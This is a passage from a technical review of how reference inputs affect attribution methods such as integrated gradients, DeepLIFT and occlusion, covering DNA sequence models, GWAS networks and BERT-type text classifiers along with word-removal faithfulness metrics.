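Integrated gradients still performed poorly with shuffled references in the same tests. It is designed to improve on gradient times input, but it sometimes did worse. Too few steps can't be the explanation, because 10 and 20 steps gave nearly identical results. Prakash and colleagues suspect the problem is the blended inputs between the reference and the real sequence. Halfway between an A and a G, for example, the network receives (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which it never saw in training. When they recorded the network's output along the line from a shuffled sequence to the real one, the output didn't change smoothly, and at some points it was further from the real sequence's output than at the start.

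The reference and the input can both be legitimate sequences even though almost every point on the line between them is out of distribution. DeepLIFT runs the network only at the two ends, which probably helps explain its advantage with shuffled copies. It loses some of that advantage with a frequency reference, because that reference is itself a blend of nucleotides.

### Agreement with Shapley values

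Another way to judge an attribution method is to compare it with a precisely defined score. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) compared attribution methods against Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, on the GATA1 and TAL1 task. A sequence of 200 positions has $2^{200}$ possible sets of positions, far too many to try, so they estimated the values by random sampling, with about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences.

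The version of DeepLIFT that had done best in 2017 came closer to the sampled Shapley values than any other method that works backwards from the output. Only sampling methods and the paper's own new method did better. However, these Shapley values use an all-zero reference, so every "absent" position is a row of zeros, and a different reference would have produced different values. The result shows that DeepLIFT approximates one definition of credit well, but it doesn't show whether that definition suits DNA.

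### What other genomic studies use

Researchers have not settled on one reference. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, which maps where proteins sit on DNA, uses 20 dinucleotide-shuffled copies, the number at which the gains levelled off in the benchmark. *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, from the genomics software package tangermeme, also uses shuffled sequences. But *An interpretable bimodal neural network characterizes the sequence and preexisting chromatin predictors* starts integrated gradients from a sequence in which all four letters are equally likely at every position. *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* compares an all-zero sequence to a black image.

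*Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, treats each row of zeros as N, the symbol biologists use for an unknown letter. A network can learn this meaning only if its training data contains unknown letters. Prakash and colleagues removed every sequence with an unknown letter from their data, so their networks could not learn it in that round of training.

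Sequences with masked stretches need a reference that is only partly shuffled. For a model of plant genes, *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* shuffles the stretches with known letters and copies the stretches of Ns unchanged, so the copied parts get exactly zero attribution.

Shuffling can fail when the model has a second input that depends on the positions of the letters. Cells attach chemical tags, called methylation, mainly where a C is followed by a G. The model in *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types* takes both the sequence and its methylation as input. A dinucleotide shuffle keeps the number of CG pairs but moves them, so the tags no longer match the letters. The resulting methylation attributions had spikes that the study describes as probably spurious.

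It solved this by computing the two sets of attributions separately. For the letters, it moved the methylation pattern to the new CG positions and ignored the methylation scores. For the methylation, it left the sequence unchanged and used a reference level of 0.95 everywhere, which represents DNA that is mostly switched off. The new attributions looked cleaner, but that doesn't establish that they are correct.

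### The average person as a reference

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares the DNA of many people to find variants, usually single-letter differences, that are associated with a disease. The input for each variant is the number of copies a person carries (0, 1 or 2). Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020), in *Deep interpretability for GWAS*, trained networks on such data and applied DeepLIFT with the average value of each variant as the reference. They chose this reference because a GWAS is meant to find out whether departures from the expected value play a part in the disease.

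If 30 per cent of the copies in a population are the variant, the average person has 0.6 copies. With that average as the reference, someone with two copies differs from it by 1.4, and someone with none differs by −0.6. Nobody has 0.6 copies, but the value lies on a meaningful scale, unlike a base that is half A and half G.

They ranked variants by their average absolute attribution over many people, which favours common variants. In a model where every copy adds the same amount to the output, a variant with a frequency of 50 per cent would score about 13 times as high as one with a frequency of 1 per cent. The ranking therefore reflects how much a variant accounts for differences across the population, and a rare variant with a strong effect can rank low.

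They tested the method on simulated data for 10,000 people with 10,000 variants, of which 10 affected the trait. On average, the 10 highest-scoring variants included 64 to 70 per cent of the true ones, depending on the population structure, compared with 0.1 per cent for random picks. But retraining the same network from a different random start changed the number of true variants found, and they tested no other reference.

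On data from 413,173 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the highest peaks for diabetes and for a measure of long-term blood sugar matched those of a conventional analysis. The match is reassuring about the strongest signals, but it can't confirm any new variants, especially as the networks didn't adjust for age, sex or ancestry.

### Why DNA is easier than language

DNA differs from text mainly in that a few numbers describe its background. Its four letters form 16 possible pairs, and a 200-letter sequence contains 199 pairs, about 12 of each on average. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and nearly all of them are missing from any given text. Ground truth is a smaller difference, because researchers can plant a known answer in text as well as in DNA.

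Shuffling also removes less from a sentence than from DNA, because a single word often carries the meaning the model detects, whereas a single DNA letter means little outside a motif. An ordinary shuffle of "the film was terrible" still contains "terrible". A shuffle that keeps neighbouring pairs changes even less, because it can only rearrange the stretches of text between repeated words. This sentence has no repeated words, so the shuffle always returns it unchanged.

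## Sentiment classifiers: zero, padding and mask tokens as references

Shuffling a sentence keeps all its words, so researchers who explain text classifiers usually replace every word's embedding with the same filler vector instead and use the result as the reference input. Most comparisons of fillers use models that label film reviews as positive or negative.

### One review, step by step

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) uses the review "the movie was good!" as an example. A BERT-type classifier splits the review into five tokens, adds a marker token at each end, and looks up an embedding for every token. Each embedding has 768 numbers in the standard-sized BERT. The classifier then computes the probability that the review is positive from these embeddings.

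Suppose the reference consists of padding tokens. The program keeps the two markers and replaces the other five embeddings with the padding token's embedding. With 50 steps, it builds 50 blends of the reference and the review. In the tenth, each word's embedding is one-fifth the original and four-fifths padding. The program then computes 768 attributions for each token, and the sum of those for "good" is that word's score.

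The classifier may not treat a row of padding tokens as an empty review, in which case all the scores are measured from the wrong starting point. The blends between padding and the review also aren't words. No token's embedding lies a fifth of the way from padding to "good", so the gradient at that point describes how the classifier responds to an input that never appeared in its training. These problems need separate fixes, because a better filler doesn't turn the blends into words, and a path through real words can still start from a bad filler.

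### Five possible fillers

Sundararajan and colleagues used the all-zero embedding, arguing that unimportant words have short embeddings. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) points out that scaling an embedding towards zero changes its length but not its direction. Each blend of a word's embedding with the zero reference is therefore a weaker version of the same word. This is an advantage if length conveys strength, but layer normalisation removes most differences in length.

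Padding tokens fill short texts up to a fixed length, so they mark positions without words. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding embedding is untrained and could by chance lie close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect instead that training may have changed the padding embedding so that it no longer gives a near-zero output.

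Both papers recommend the mask token. BERT was trained to predict words that had been replaced by this token, so the token has stood in for words of every kind. Enguehard argues that its embedding should therefore ideally be equally close to every word's. But a mask token also prompts the model to predict the missing word, and the rest of a glowing review gives plenty of clues. This matters less when every word is masked, because no words remain to predict from.

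The unknown-word token stands for words outside the vocabulary. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) note in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that a classifier can encounter this token during training on its task, which may not be true of the mask token. However, the unknown-word token still represents a word, perhaps a rare name, and the model may have learned to treat it as one.

Another possible reference is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. It is not tied to any particular word, just as a reference made of letter frequencies is not tied to any particular DNA sequence. But the average gives rare tokens the same weight as "the", and no text contains a token with this average embedding.

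### What "near zero" means with two labels

Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a reference with a near-zero score, and they also describe the prediction there as neutral. A reference can fit both descriptions in a network with 1,000 labels, because an even split gives each label a probability of 0.001. With two labels it can't, because an even split gives each label 0.5, and a probability near zero for "positive" puts the probability of "negative" near one.

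The reference's score changes the attributions. If a review has a 0.95 probability of being positive and the reference has 0.5, the attributions add up to 0.45. If the reference has 0.05, they add up to 0.90 and describe how the review differs from a strongly negative one.

Many programs avoid this by explaining the logit, a raw score that the model turns into a probability. For a probability $p$ of "positive", the logit is

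$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is zero at an even split. "Near zero" is then the right condition after all.

Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a model's output for references made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens:

| Reference | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

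Several of these outputs exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities. If they are logits as defined above, the outputs at 50 tokens correspond to probabilities of 0.52 for the mask reference and 0.67 for the padding reference. The mask reference would then be nearly neutral at 25 tokens or more, while the padding reference would favour one label at every length. Neither would be neutral for a text as short as "the movie was good!". But a two-label model can also have a separate raw score for each label. If the table shows only one of these scores, we can't tell from a value near zero whether the reference is neutral, because the probability also depends on the other score.

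*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) defines the neutral output as the value at which the user's decision changes, set to 0.5 for the paper's two-label models. Infinitely many inputs can produce that output. To choose one for a single-layer network, the paper sets every feature to the same percentile of its values in the data, or to the mirror-image percentile (the 30th instead of the 70th, for example) if the feature lowers the output. It then adjusts the percentile until the output is neutral.

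They tested an extended version of this on small networks, using synthetic data and records of credit-card defaults. Their reference was the only one for which removing features steadily brought the output to an even split, partly because they chose it to give that output. The method also relies on percentiles, which words don't have, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, so it can't be applied directly to BERT.

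A score of 0.5 also doesn't prove that a text is empty, since a review that praises the acting and condemns the script could get the same score. And 0.5 isn't always the output to expect without information. In a collection of Wikipedia comments that Bastings and colleagues use, 9 per cent are toxic, so a classifier given no information about a comment should put the probability that it is toxic at about 0.09. A reference with that score helps to explain what the words added to the prediction, while one that scores 0.5 helps to explain why the classifier chose one class over the other.

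### Paths through real words

Sanyal and Ren kept the padding token as the reference and changed the path. Their method, Discretized Integrated Gradients, moves from the word back to the reference through points close to real words:

1. The program looks up the nearest neighbours of the current word among the embeddings and picks one as an anchor.
2. It keeps each of the anchor's numbers that lies between the word's value and the reference's value. Any other number is replaced with the word's value, moved one step towards the reference.
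3. The corrected anchor becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the original anchor.
4. At the end, the program multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point and adds up the results.

Suppose a number is 0.8 for the word and 0.2 for the reference, and the path has 30 steps. An anchor value of 0.5 lies between the two, so it stays, but 0.9 is replaced with 0.78, which is 0.8 minus a thirtieth of the distance from 0.8 to 0.2. This correction makes every number move steadily in one direction, which Sanyal and Ren considered necessary for the sum to be valid, though Enguehard later pointed out that it isn't. Sanyal and Ren tried two rules for picking the anchor: the neighbour that needs the smallest correction, and the neighbour with the most numbers already in range.

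They tested the method on BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained differently. The texts were film reviews, with short passages from SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes and full reviews from IMDB. One of their measures was comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted label's probability after deleting the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores, where a larger fall is better.

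Discretized Integrated Gradients outperformed ordinary Integrated Gradients in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on SST2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310, and the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. People who ranked the highlights for 50 sentences from each of two datasets also preferred the discretized method, although that shows only which explanations they found convincing.

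One of Sanyal and Ren's own checks makes the reason for the gain less clear. When they replaced the search for neighbours with random words from the whole vocabulary, the method still achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement in the log-odds score on IMDB reviews with DistilBERT. This score measures how far the predicted label's log-probability falls when padding replaces the top words, so lower is better. It was −0.446 for the ordinary method, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 for the best version. They take this as evidence that being near any real word helps. But a path from "good" to padding through unrelated words is not a natural way to remove "good" gradually.

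Sinha Roy and Kundu thought that such paths could stray too far. Their Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients first places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then looks for a real word near each point and corrects it as before. They also changed the reference from padding to the mask token. On SST2, comprehensiveness for DistilBERT rose from 0.301 with the 2021 method to 0.389, but for BERT it stayed at 0.293. They then tested a BERT model that finds answers in a passage. On 950 questions, comprehensiveness for the start of the answer was 0.742, compared with 0.732 for ordinary integrated gradients.

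This comparison can't separate the effect of the path from that of the reference. Their scores for ordinary integrated gradients on SST2 exactly match those that Sanyal and Ren had obtained with padding, so the new method apparently used a different reference as well as a different path. The attributions also summed inaccurately, with a median gap of between 15 and 31 per cent between their sum and the actual change in output, far above the 5 per cent limit that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

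### One word at a time

Enguehard saw another problem with the straight line: when every word fades at once, the blended sentence may mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore fades one word at a time. For "good", the reference is the original review with only "good" replaced by the mask token. The program builds blends between the mask embedding and the embedding of "good", leaves the other words unchanged, computes the attributions for "good" and adds them up. It repeats this for each of the other words, then divides all the scores by a common number to put them on a standard scale.

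Enguehard ran this and the earlier methods with both padding and mask references. The table gives comprehensiveness, with the padding result before the mask result:

| Reviews | Model | Ordinary: padding, mask | Discretized: padding, mask | Sequential: padding, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.251, 0.445 | 0.310, 0.384 | 0.466, 0.473 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.235, 0.345 | 0.292, 0.287 | 0.393, 0.392 |
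| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.186, 0.534 | 0.297, 0.304 | 0.585, 0.564 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.117, 0.302 | 0.192, 0.207 | 0.352, 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.208, 0.341 | 0.257, 0.273 | 0.378, 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.201, 0.307 | 0.267, 0.293 | 0.360, 0.390 |

Gradient times input uses no reference, so it serves as a control. Its comprehensiveness differs by less than 0.01 between the two sets of results, so that test seems to have stayed the same. The log-odds test seems to have changed. For BERT on SST2, the control's log-odds score went from −0.454 to −0.263, perhaps because the program filled the gaps with whichever token it was testing.

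Switching the reference from padding to the mask token improved ordinary integrated gradients in all six rows. The gain was larger than that from replacing the straight line with a path through real words. With the mask token as the reference, the straight line beat the discretized path in every row. It also scored higher than Sinha Roy and Kundu's method on the same models and collections, although their IMDB sample was different. The paths through real words may therefore have been making up for a poor reference. The straight line still passes through points that aren't words, which is a reason for caution, but in these tests those points did less harm than padding.

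### Why the path drops out

Sequential Integrated Gradients had the highest comprehensiveness in most of these tests, and its scores hardly depended on the reference. A short derivation shows what the method computes.

Let $x$ be the review and $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ the same review with word $i$ masked. The attribution of the $j$-th number in the word's embedding is

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^{\,i}_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(z_\alpha)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha , \qquad z_\alpha = \bar{x}^{\,i} + \alpha\,(x - \bar{x}^{\,i}) .$$

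Let $g(\alpha) = F(z_\alpha)$ be the output along the line. As in the proof of completeness, its rate of change is the sum of distance times gradient over all the input numbers. The distance is zero for every word except word $i$, because the other words are the same at both ends. Only the terms for word $i$ remain:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i}) .$$

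The right-hand side is the output for the full review minus the output with that word masked. Before the final rescaling, the score for "good" therefore equals its occlusion score with a mask token. The rescaling divides every word's score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking.

Enguehard presents this equation as a form of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues show that completeness holds for any smooth path, so a curved path, or one through real words, would give a word the same score as the straight line. In ordinary integrated gradients, completeness fixes only the total, and the path determines how the words share it. When only one word changes, it gets the whole amount. The path still affects how that amount is divided among the 768 numbers, but the word's score is the sum of those shares, which stays the same.

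The integration is then unnecessary. For a 25-word sentence, Sequential Integrated Gradients with 50 steps computes 1,250 gradients. Masking each word in turn needs 26 runs of the model, with no gradients and no approximation error. Computing Enguehard's scores for 2,000 IMDB reviews took around five days for BERT. When Enguehard cut the number of steps from 50 to 10 for BERT on SST2, comprehensiveness fell from 0.392 to 0.373. In theory the number of steps should make no difference, so the lower score reflects approximation error.

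The high scores also need a different explanation, because Sequential Integrated Gradients closely resembles the test and can be expected to do well on it. Comprehensiveness measures how much deleting the top-ranked words lowers the output, and Sequential Integrated Gradients ranks words by how much masking them lowers the output.

Masking one word at a time can also understate or overstate a word's contribution. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough to make the classifier confident, masking one of them changes almost nothing, so both get scores near zero. Scores are too high when the output depends on two inputs together, as in the earlier multiplication example with input (2, 3) and a reference of zeros. Setting either number to zero removes the whole output, so each gets a score of 6, and the scores add up to 12 although the output is only 6. Ordinary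 integrated gradients gives each number a score of 3.

### A test with planted cues

Bastings and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2022, avoided deletion scores and planted a known answer in the data, as the DNA researchers had done with motifs. They copied real examples from SST2, IMDB and the Wikipedia comments, inserted tokens that the original data doesn't contain, and labelled each copy according to these tokens. The copies enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent.

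There were three kinds of cue. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, the token counted only if another special token was present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. For both two-token cues, one of the tokens was also added to some of the original examples without changing the label, so that a token on its own would not indicate the label. BERT classifiers trained on the enlarged data got 99.9 per cent of the planted test examples right on average, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50 per cent. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the predictions, and a good attribution method should rank them at the top.

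They ran integrated gradients in eight configurations, combining two references, two kinds of output (logit or probability) and two numbers of steps (100 or 1,000). For BERT, the references were zeros and the mask token, and the results also include padding. The table gives precision with 100 steps, where precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. The last column is the average over all three cues and three datasets.

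| Reference | Output explained | SST2, single token | IMDB, single token | Comments, single token | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Logit | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Zero | Probability | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Mask | Logit | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Mask | Probability | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Padding | Logit | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Padding | Probability | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

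The mask reference did best overall, but only when the program explained the logit. When the cue was a single token planted in an IMDB review, that token ranked first on average with the mask reference and the logit. It ranked 105th with zeros and 120th with padding. A developer who read only the top of the list would usually have found the cue with the mask reference and often missed it with the other two. Taking 1,000 steps made little difference, except when the mask reference was used with probabilities on the cue that needed a second token.

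With zeros as the reference, the results were the same for both outputs and nearly the same as for gradient times input, so the steps along the line added almost nothing. Layer normalisation may be the reason, since it can cancel the scaling. The padding results differ from the zero results, so this BERT model's padding embedding can't have been all zeros, although Enguehard describes it that way.

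The reference mattered much less for an LSTM, the older type of network used in the 2017 text applications. Average precision with logits was 0.88 for zeros, 0.84 for the unknown-word token and 0.82 for padding. So zeros may have been a reasonable choice for the early models, even though they did poorly on BERT.

The best method for BERT, the length of each token's plain gradient, used no reference and found the planted tokens with an average precision of 0.98. Gradient length doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the output. This ranking of methods may not hold for subtler patterns in ordinary language, because a made-up token that determines the label is an unusually sharp cue and each result comes from a single trained model.

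### The mask token does worst on a RoBERTa model

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion about the mask token. They explained the outputs of BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, a focus on setting and achieving goals. Scores can be positive or negative, so a score of zero is also a natural neutral point.

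They compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings on 4,735 tweets and sentences from four collections, with 300 steps. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which is the change in output when the program keeps only the top words and should be small. The results were similar, but the mask token was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness, and also on sufficiency when the program kept few words. The other three references were about equal.

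Zeros gave the output closest to zero at most text lengths. The average embedding and padding gave outputs further from zero on long texts, with a peak on short ones. The mask token gave the smallest gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output, but that gap measures only how accurate the calculation is. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros. Three psychologists then judged the zero-reference explanations of 178 texts and found that most of the highlighted words expressed agency, but they didn't rate explanations made with any other reference.

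With zeros as the reference, Sequential Integrated Gradients improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per text, versus 0.45 for ordinary integrated gradients. Setting one word to zero at a time would have given the same scores, by the masking identity, and taken less time.

These results are hard to reconcile with Enguehard's, in which RoBERTa sentiment classifiers also did better with the mask token. The conflict could arise because BERTAgent predicts a number instead of choosing between two labels, or because Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by the size of their scores regardless of sign. It suggests that the type of model alone isn't enough to choose a reference, and that references need to be checked on each trained classifier.

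### Practice since then

BERT dates from 2018, and DistilBERT and RoBERTa from 2019, so even the newer comparisons used old and fairly small models. Recent papers also still use different references. *DBR* (2025) uses all-zero embeddings to find words that a classifier relies on as shortcuts. It scores each word by the norm of its attribution vector instead of the sum of the vector's entries, so the scores no longer satisfy completeness. *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and drug disorders from health records, uses a sequence of padding tokens.

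Many models that generate text from left to right have no mask token. For these, Enguehard suggests padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zeros. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) used zeros as the reference for a large language model and reports that much of the path ran through out-of-distribution inputs and that the attributions were poor. Although the paper promotes a competing method that needs about a twentieth of the computation, its findings are consistent with the results for BERT.

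*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the reference for a model that learned to fill in masked tokens at every position, and argues that the token therefore means "no information" to that model. This is a stronger argument than the one for using BERT's mask token in a classifier. But it applies mainly to the two ends of the path from reference to input, because replacing tokens with masks in training doesn't show the model a blend of the two.

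## Removing words from text classifiers: what to put in their place

A reference input made of mask or padding tokens replaces every word of a text. Occlusion and the deletion scores that researchers use to compare explanations replace only a few words, so the classifier has to handle a sentence with filler among the real words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

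### Five ways to remove a word

Suppose a program removes "good" from the review "the movie was good!".

| Method | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Cutting the word out | Four tokens, with "!" moved up to fourth place |
| Zero embedding | Five tokens, with zeros in place of the embedding of "good" |
| Mask token | Five tokens, with the mask token in fourth place |
| Hiding from attention | Five tokens, but the others cannot draw on the fourth |
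| Averaging over substitutes | Several complete reviews, each with a likely word in the gap |

A word can be hidden from a Transformer's attention without putting another word in its place. Each layer updates a token using a weighted average over all the tokens, with attention weights that add up to 1. To hide "good", the program sets its weight to zero and scales up the rest so that they still add up to 1. If the weights for the five tokens were 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, they become 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.2.

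Averaging over substitutes uses a language model to guess the missing word. If $r$ is the rest of the text and $w$ a possible word for the gap, the probability of label $y$ is

$$p(y \mid r) = \sum_w p(w \mid r)\, p(y \mid r, w) .$$

Suppose the language model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "great", 0.3 to "bad" and 0.2 to "long", and the classifier's probabilities that the completed reviews are positive are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.40. The weighted average is 0.57. In practice, Hase and colleagues sampled ten completions from BERT or RoBERTa. Only this method of the five always gives the classifier a text without gaps, but it took over ten times as long as the others.

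### Accuracy as a measure of unfamiliarity

They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SST2, a set of film-review sentences, and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. If one method left the classifier less accurate than another that removed the same tokens, they attributed the difference to how out-of-distribution the altered texts were.

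The two best methods were replacing words with the mask token and hiding them from attention. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST2 for BERT, and by up to 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST2 for RoBERTa. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST2, which fits the poor results of zero references on BERT in the planted-token test.

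Averaging over substitutes did worst, often by more than 10 points, but the comparison was unfair. For each of the other four methods, the program made ten altered copies of each text, each with different tokens missing, and took a majority vote. For averaging, it made only one copy, to save time. When 80 per cent of the tokens are removed, a given token has an 80 per cent chance of being missing from a single copy, but only about an 11 per cent chance of being missing from all ten ($0.8^{10}$). The other methods therefore used far more of the text. The ranking of those four is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence about averaging.

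### How the random seed gets into an explanation

As Sturmfels and colleagues noted for images, a deletion may lower the output only because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues, who trace this objection to Hooker and colleagues, think it is too weak. For a single trained classifier, replacing the word caused the output to change, so there are no separate effects to disentangle. Asking what the output would have been if the altered text had resembled the training data means asking about a different classifier, trained on different data.

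They argue that readers take an attribution to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence. But the model has learned nothing about kinds of input that never occurred in training, so its output on them depends more on the random seed and on choices its designers made beforehand. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. An explanation based on such outputs therefore doesn't show what the reader thinks it shows. They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

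Their example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the program replaces the word with the mask token. This leaves only the mask token as input, so every attribution uses the same model output. The dictionary doesn't contain the mask token, so the training data doesn't determine what that output should be.

For example, suppose two classifiers, trained with different seeds, both give "good" a 0.9 probability of being positive and "dreadful" a 0.1 probability. The first gives the mask token 0.5, so the attributions are 0.4 for "good" and −0.4 for "dreadful". The second gives the mask token 0.8, so the attributions are 0.1 and −0.7. "Good" seems to matter little to the second classifier, although both learned the same thing from the dictionary.

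BERT's original training included the mask token, but predicting hidden words doesn't determine how positive a hidden word should be. A more serious limitation is that the example is extreme. When only one word in a 25-word review is masked, the other 24 still constrain the output, so the seed probably matters less. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work on neural networks' sensitivity to seeds as evidence that seeds matter, but leave the size of their influence on explanations to future research.

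### Training on altered inputs

Their remedy is to make the altered texts familiar. For every text in a training batch, the program adds a copy with the same label in which only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens remain. It picks the tokens at random, because computing real explanations during training would be too expensive. The classifiers lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets:

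| Dataset | Ordinary training, per cent correct | With altered copies, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 |
| SST2 | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 |

In return, accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points in the test on SNLI with BERT. The removal methods also gave nearly the same results, though averaging was too slow to include. With 80 per cent of the tokens removed, accuracy was only 2.23 points lower with zero embeddings than with hiding the tokens from attention. An all-zero vector can therefore stand for a missing word if the classifier has trained with it in that role.

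What an empty text comes to mean after such training follows from the usual training objective. Suppose the program masks every token, so that the classifier can't tell one text from another, and a share $q$ of these texts is positive. If the classifier outputs the probability $p$, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1 - q)\ln(1 - p) ,$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. Training therefore pushes the output for an empty text towards the frequency of the label. For the classifier of toxic comments, that is 0.09, the output it should give without information. (Masking preserves the length of the text, so if toxic comments tend to be shorter, the classifier can still use that.)

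The copies in this recipe always keep some tokens, so the classifier rarely receives a completely empty text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, closed most of this gap with masked fine-tuning. Half of each batch stays unchanged. For each text in the other half, the program draws a random masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masks that share of the tokens at random. They argue that ordinary classifiers are badly prepared for this, because models like BERT are pretrained with only about 12 to 15 per cent of tokens masked and probably forget the mask token during fine-tuning.

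Madsen and colleagues also test whether the altered texts are familiar to the model. They run randomly masked validation texts through it and record how its internal activations are distributed. They then mask a test text according to an explanation and calculate a p-value for how unusual the resulting activations are. The test is needed even after masked fine-tuning, because an explanation might mask all the sentiment words and nothing else, which random masking seldom does. A very small p-value shows that the text is out-of-distribution, but they acknowledge that a large one doesn't prove the text is familiar.

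### Does retraining explain a different model?

Both groups raise this objection to earlier methods. One is ROAR (Remove and Retrain), in which Hooker and colleagues delete the top-ranked features from the data and train a new model to see how much accuracy it loses. Hase and colleagues also object to EVAL-X, which evaluates explanations with a separate model. In both cases, the result describes a model other than the one that made the predictions.

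Training a classifier on texts with random gaps avoids the problem if that classifier is the one put into use. It doesn't help someone who wants to explain a classifier that is already in use, because retraining would produce a second classifier, which may rely on different words. For instance, if "superb" and "wonderful" appear in the same review, an ordinary classifier might rely on "superb" alone, whereas training with random gaps encourages it to learn both.

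On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the two kinds of classifier differ by only 0.4 points in accuracy, but their deletion scores show that they respond very differently to missing words. For a classifier that can't be retrained, the best available advice is to replace words with the mask token or hide them from attention, based on the first result of Hase and colleagues.

### Why a score needs a reference too

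The scores in question are sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both familiar from the sentiment classifiers. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for the full text $x$. Let $x_{\text{keep}}$ be the text with only the top-ranked words kept, and $x_{\text{drop}}$ the text with only those words removed. Then

$$\text{Suff} = p(x) - p(x_{\text{keep}}), \qquad \text{Comp} = p(x) - p(x_{\text{drop}}) .$$

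Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better. Hase and colleagues average each score over explanations that select 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens.

Both formulas require a replacement for the removed words. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.60 when a mask token replaces "good" and to 0.75 when a zero vector does. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 with the mask token and 0.20 with the zero vector, although the explanation and the classifier are the same.

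Training on altered texts also changes the scores. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for random search and integrated gradients. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. Integrated gradients here uses a row of mask tokens as its reference.

| Dataset | Random search: ordinary, altered copies | Integrated gradients: ordinary, altered copies |
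|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.4, 84.6 | 34.0, 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 55.8, 31.6 | 16.8, 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.8, 26.5 | 26.5, 20.9 |
| FEVER | 32.5, 18.8 | 17.8, 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 35.3, 22.2 | 15.5, 11.8 |

For random search, the scores drop on every dataset, by as much as 24 points on BoolQ. On SNLI its sufficiency also gets worse, from −1.5 to 15.4. (A negative value means that the classifier was more confident with a few words than with the whole text.) Hase and colleagues explain that on unfamiliar texts, a search can more easily stumble on a set of words that sends the confidence to 0 or 1. The ordinary classifier scores high partly because it behaves erratically on texts with gaps, not because it is easier to explain.

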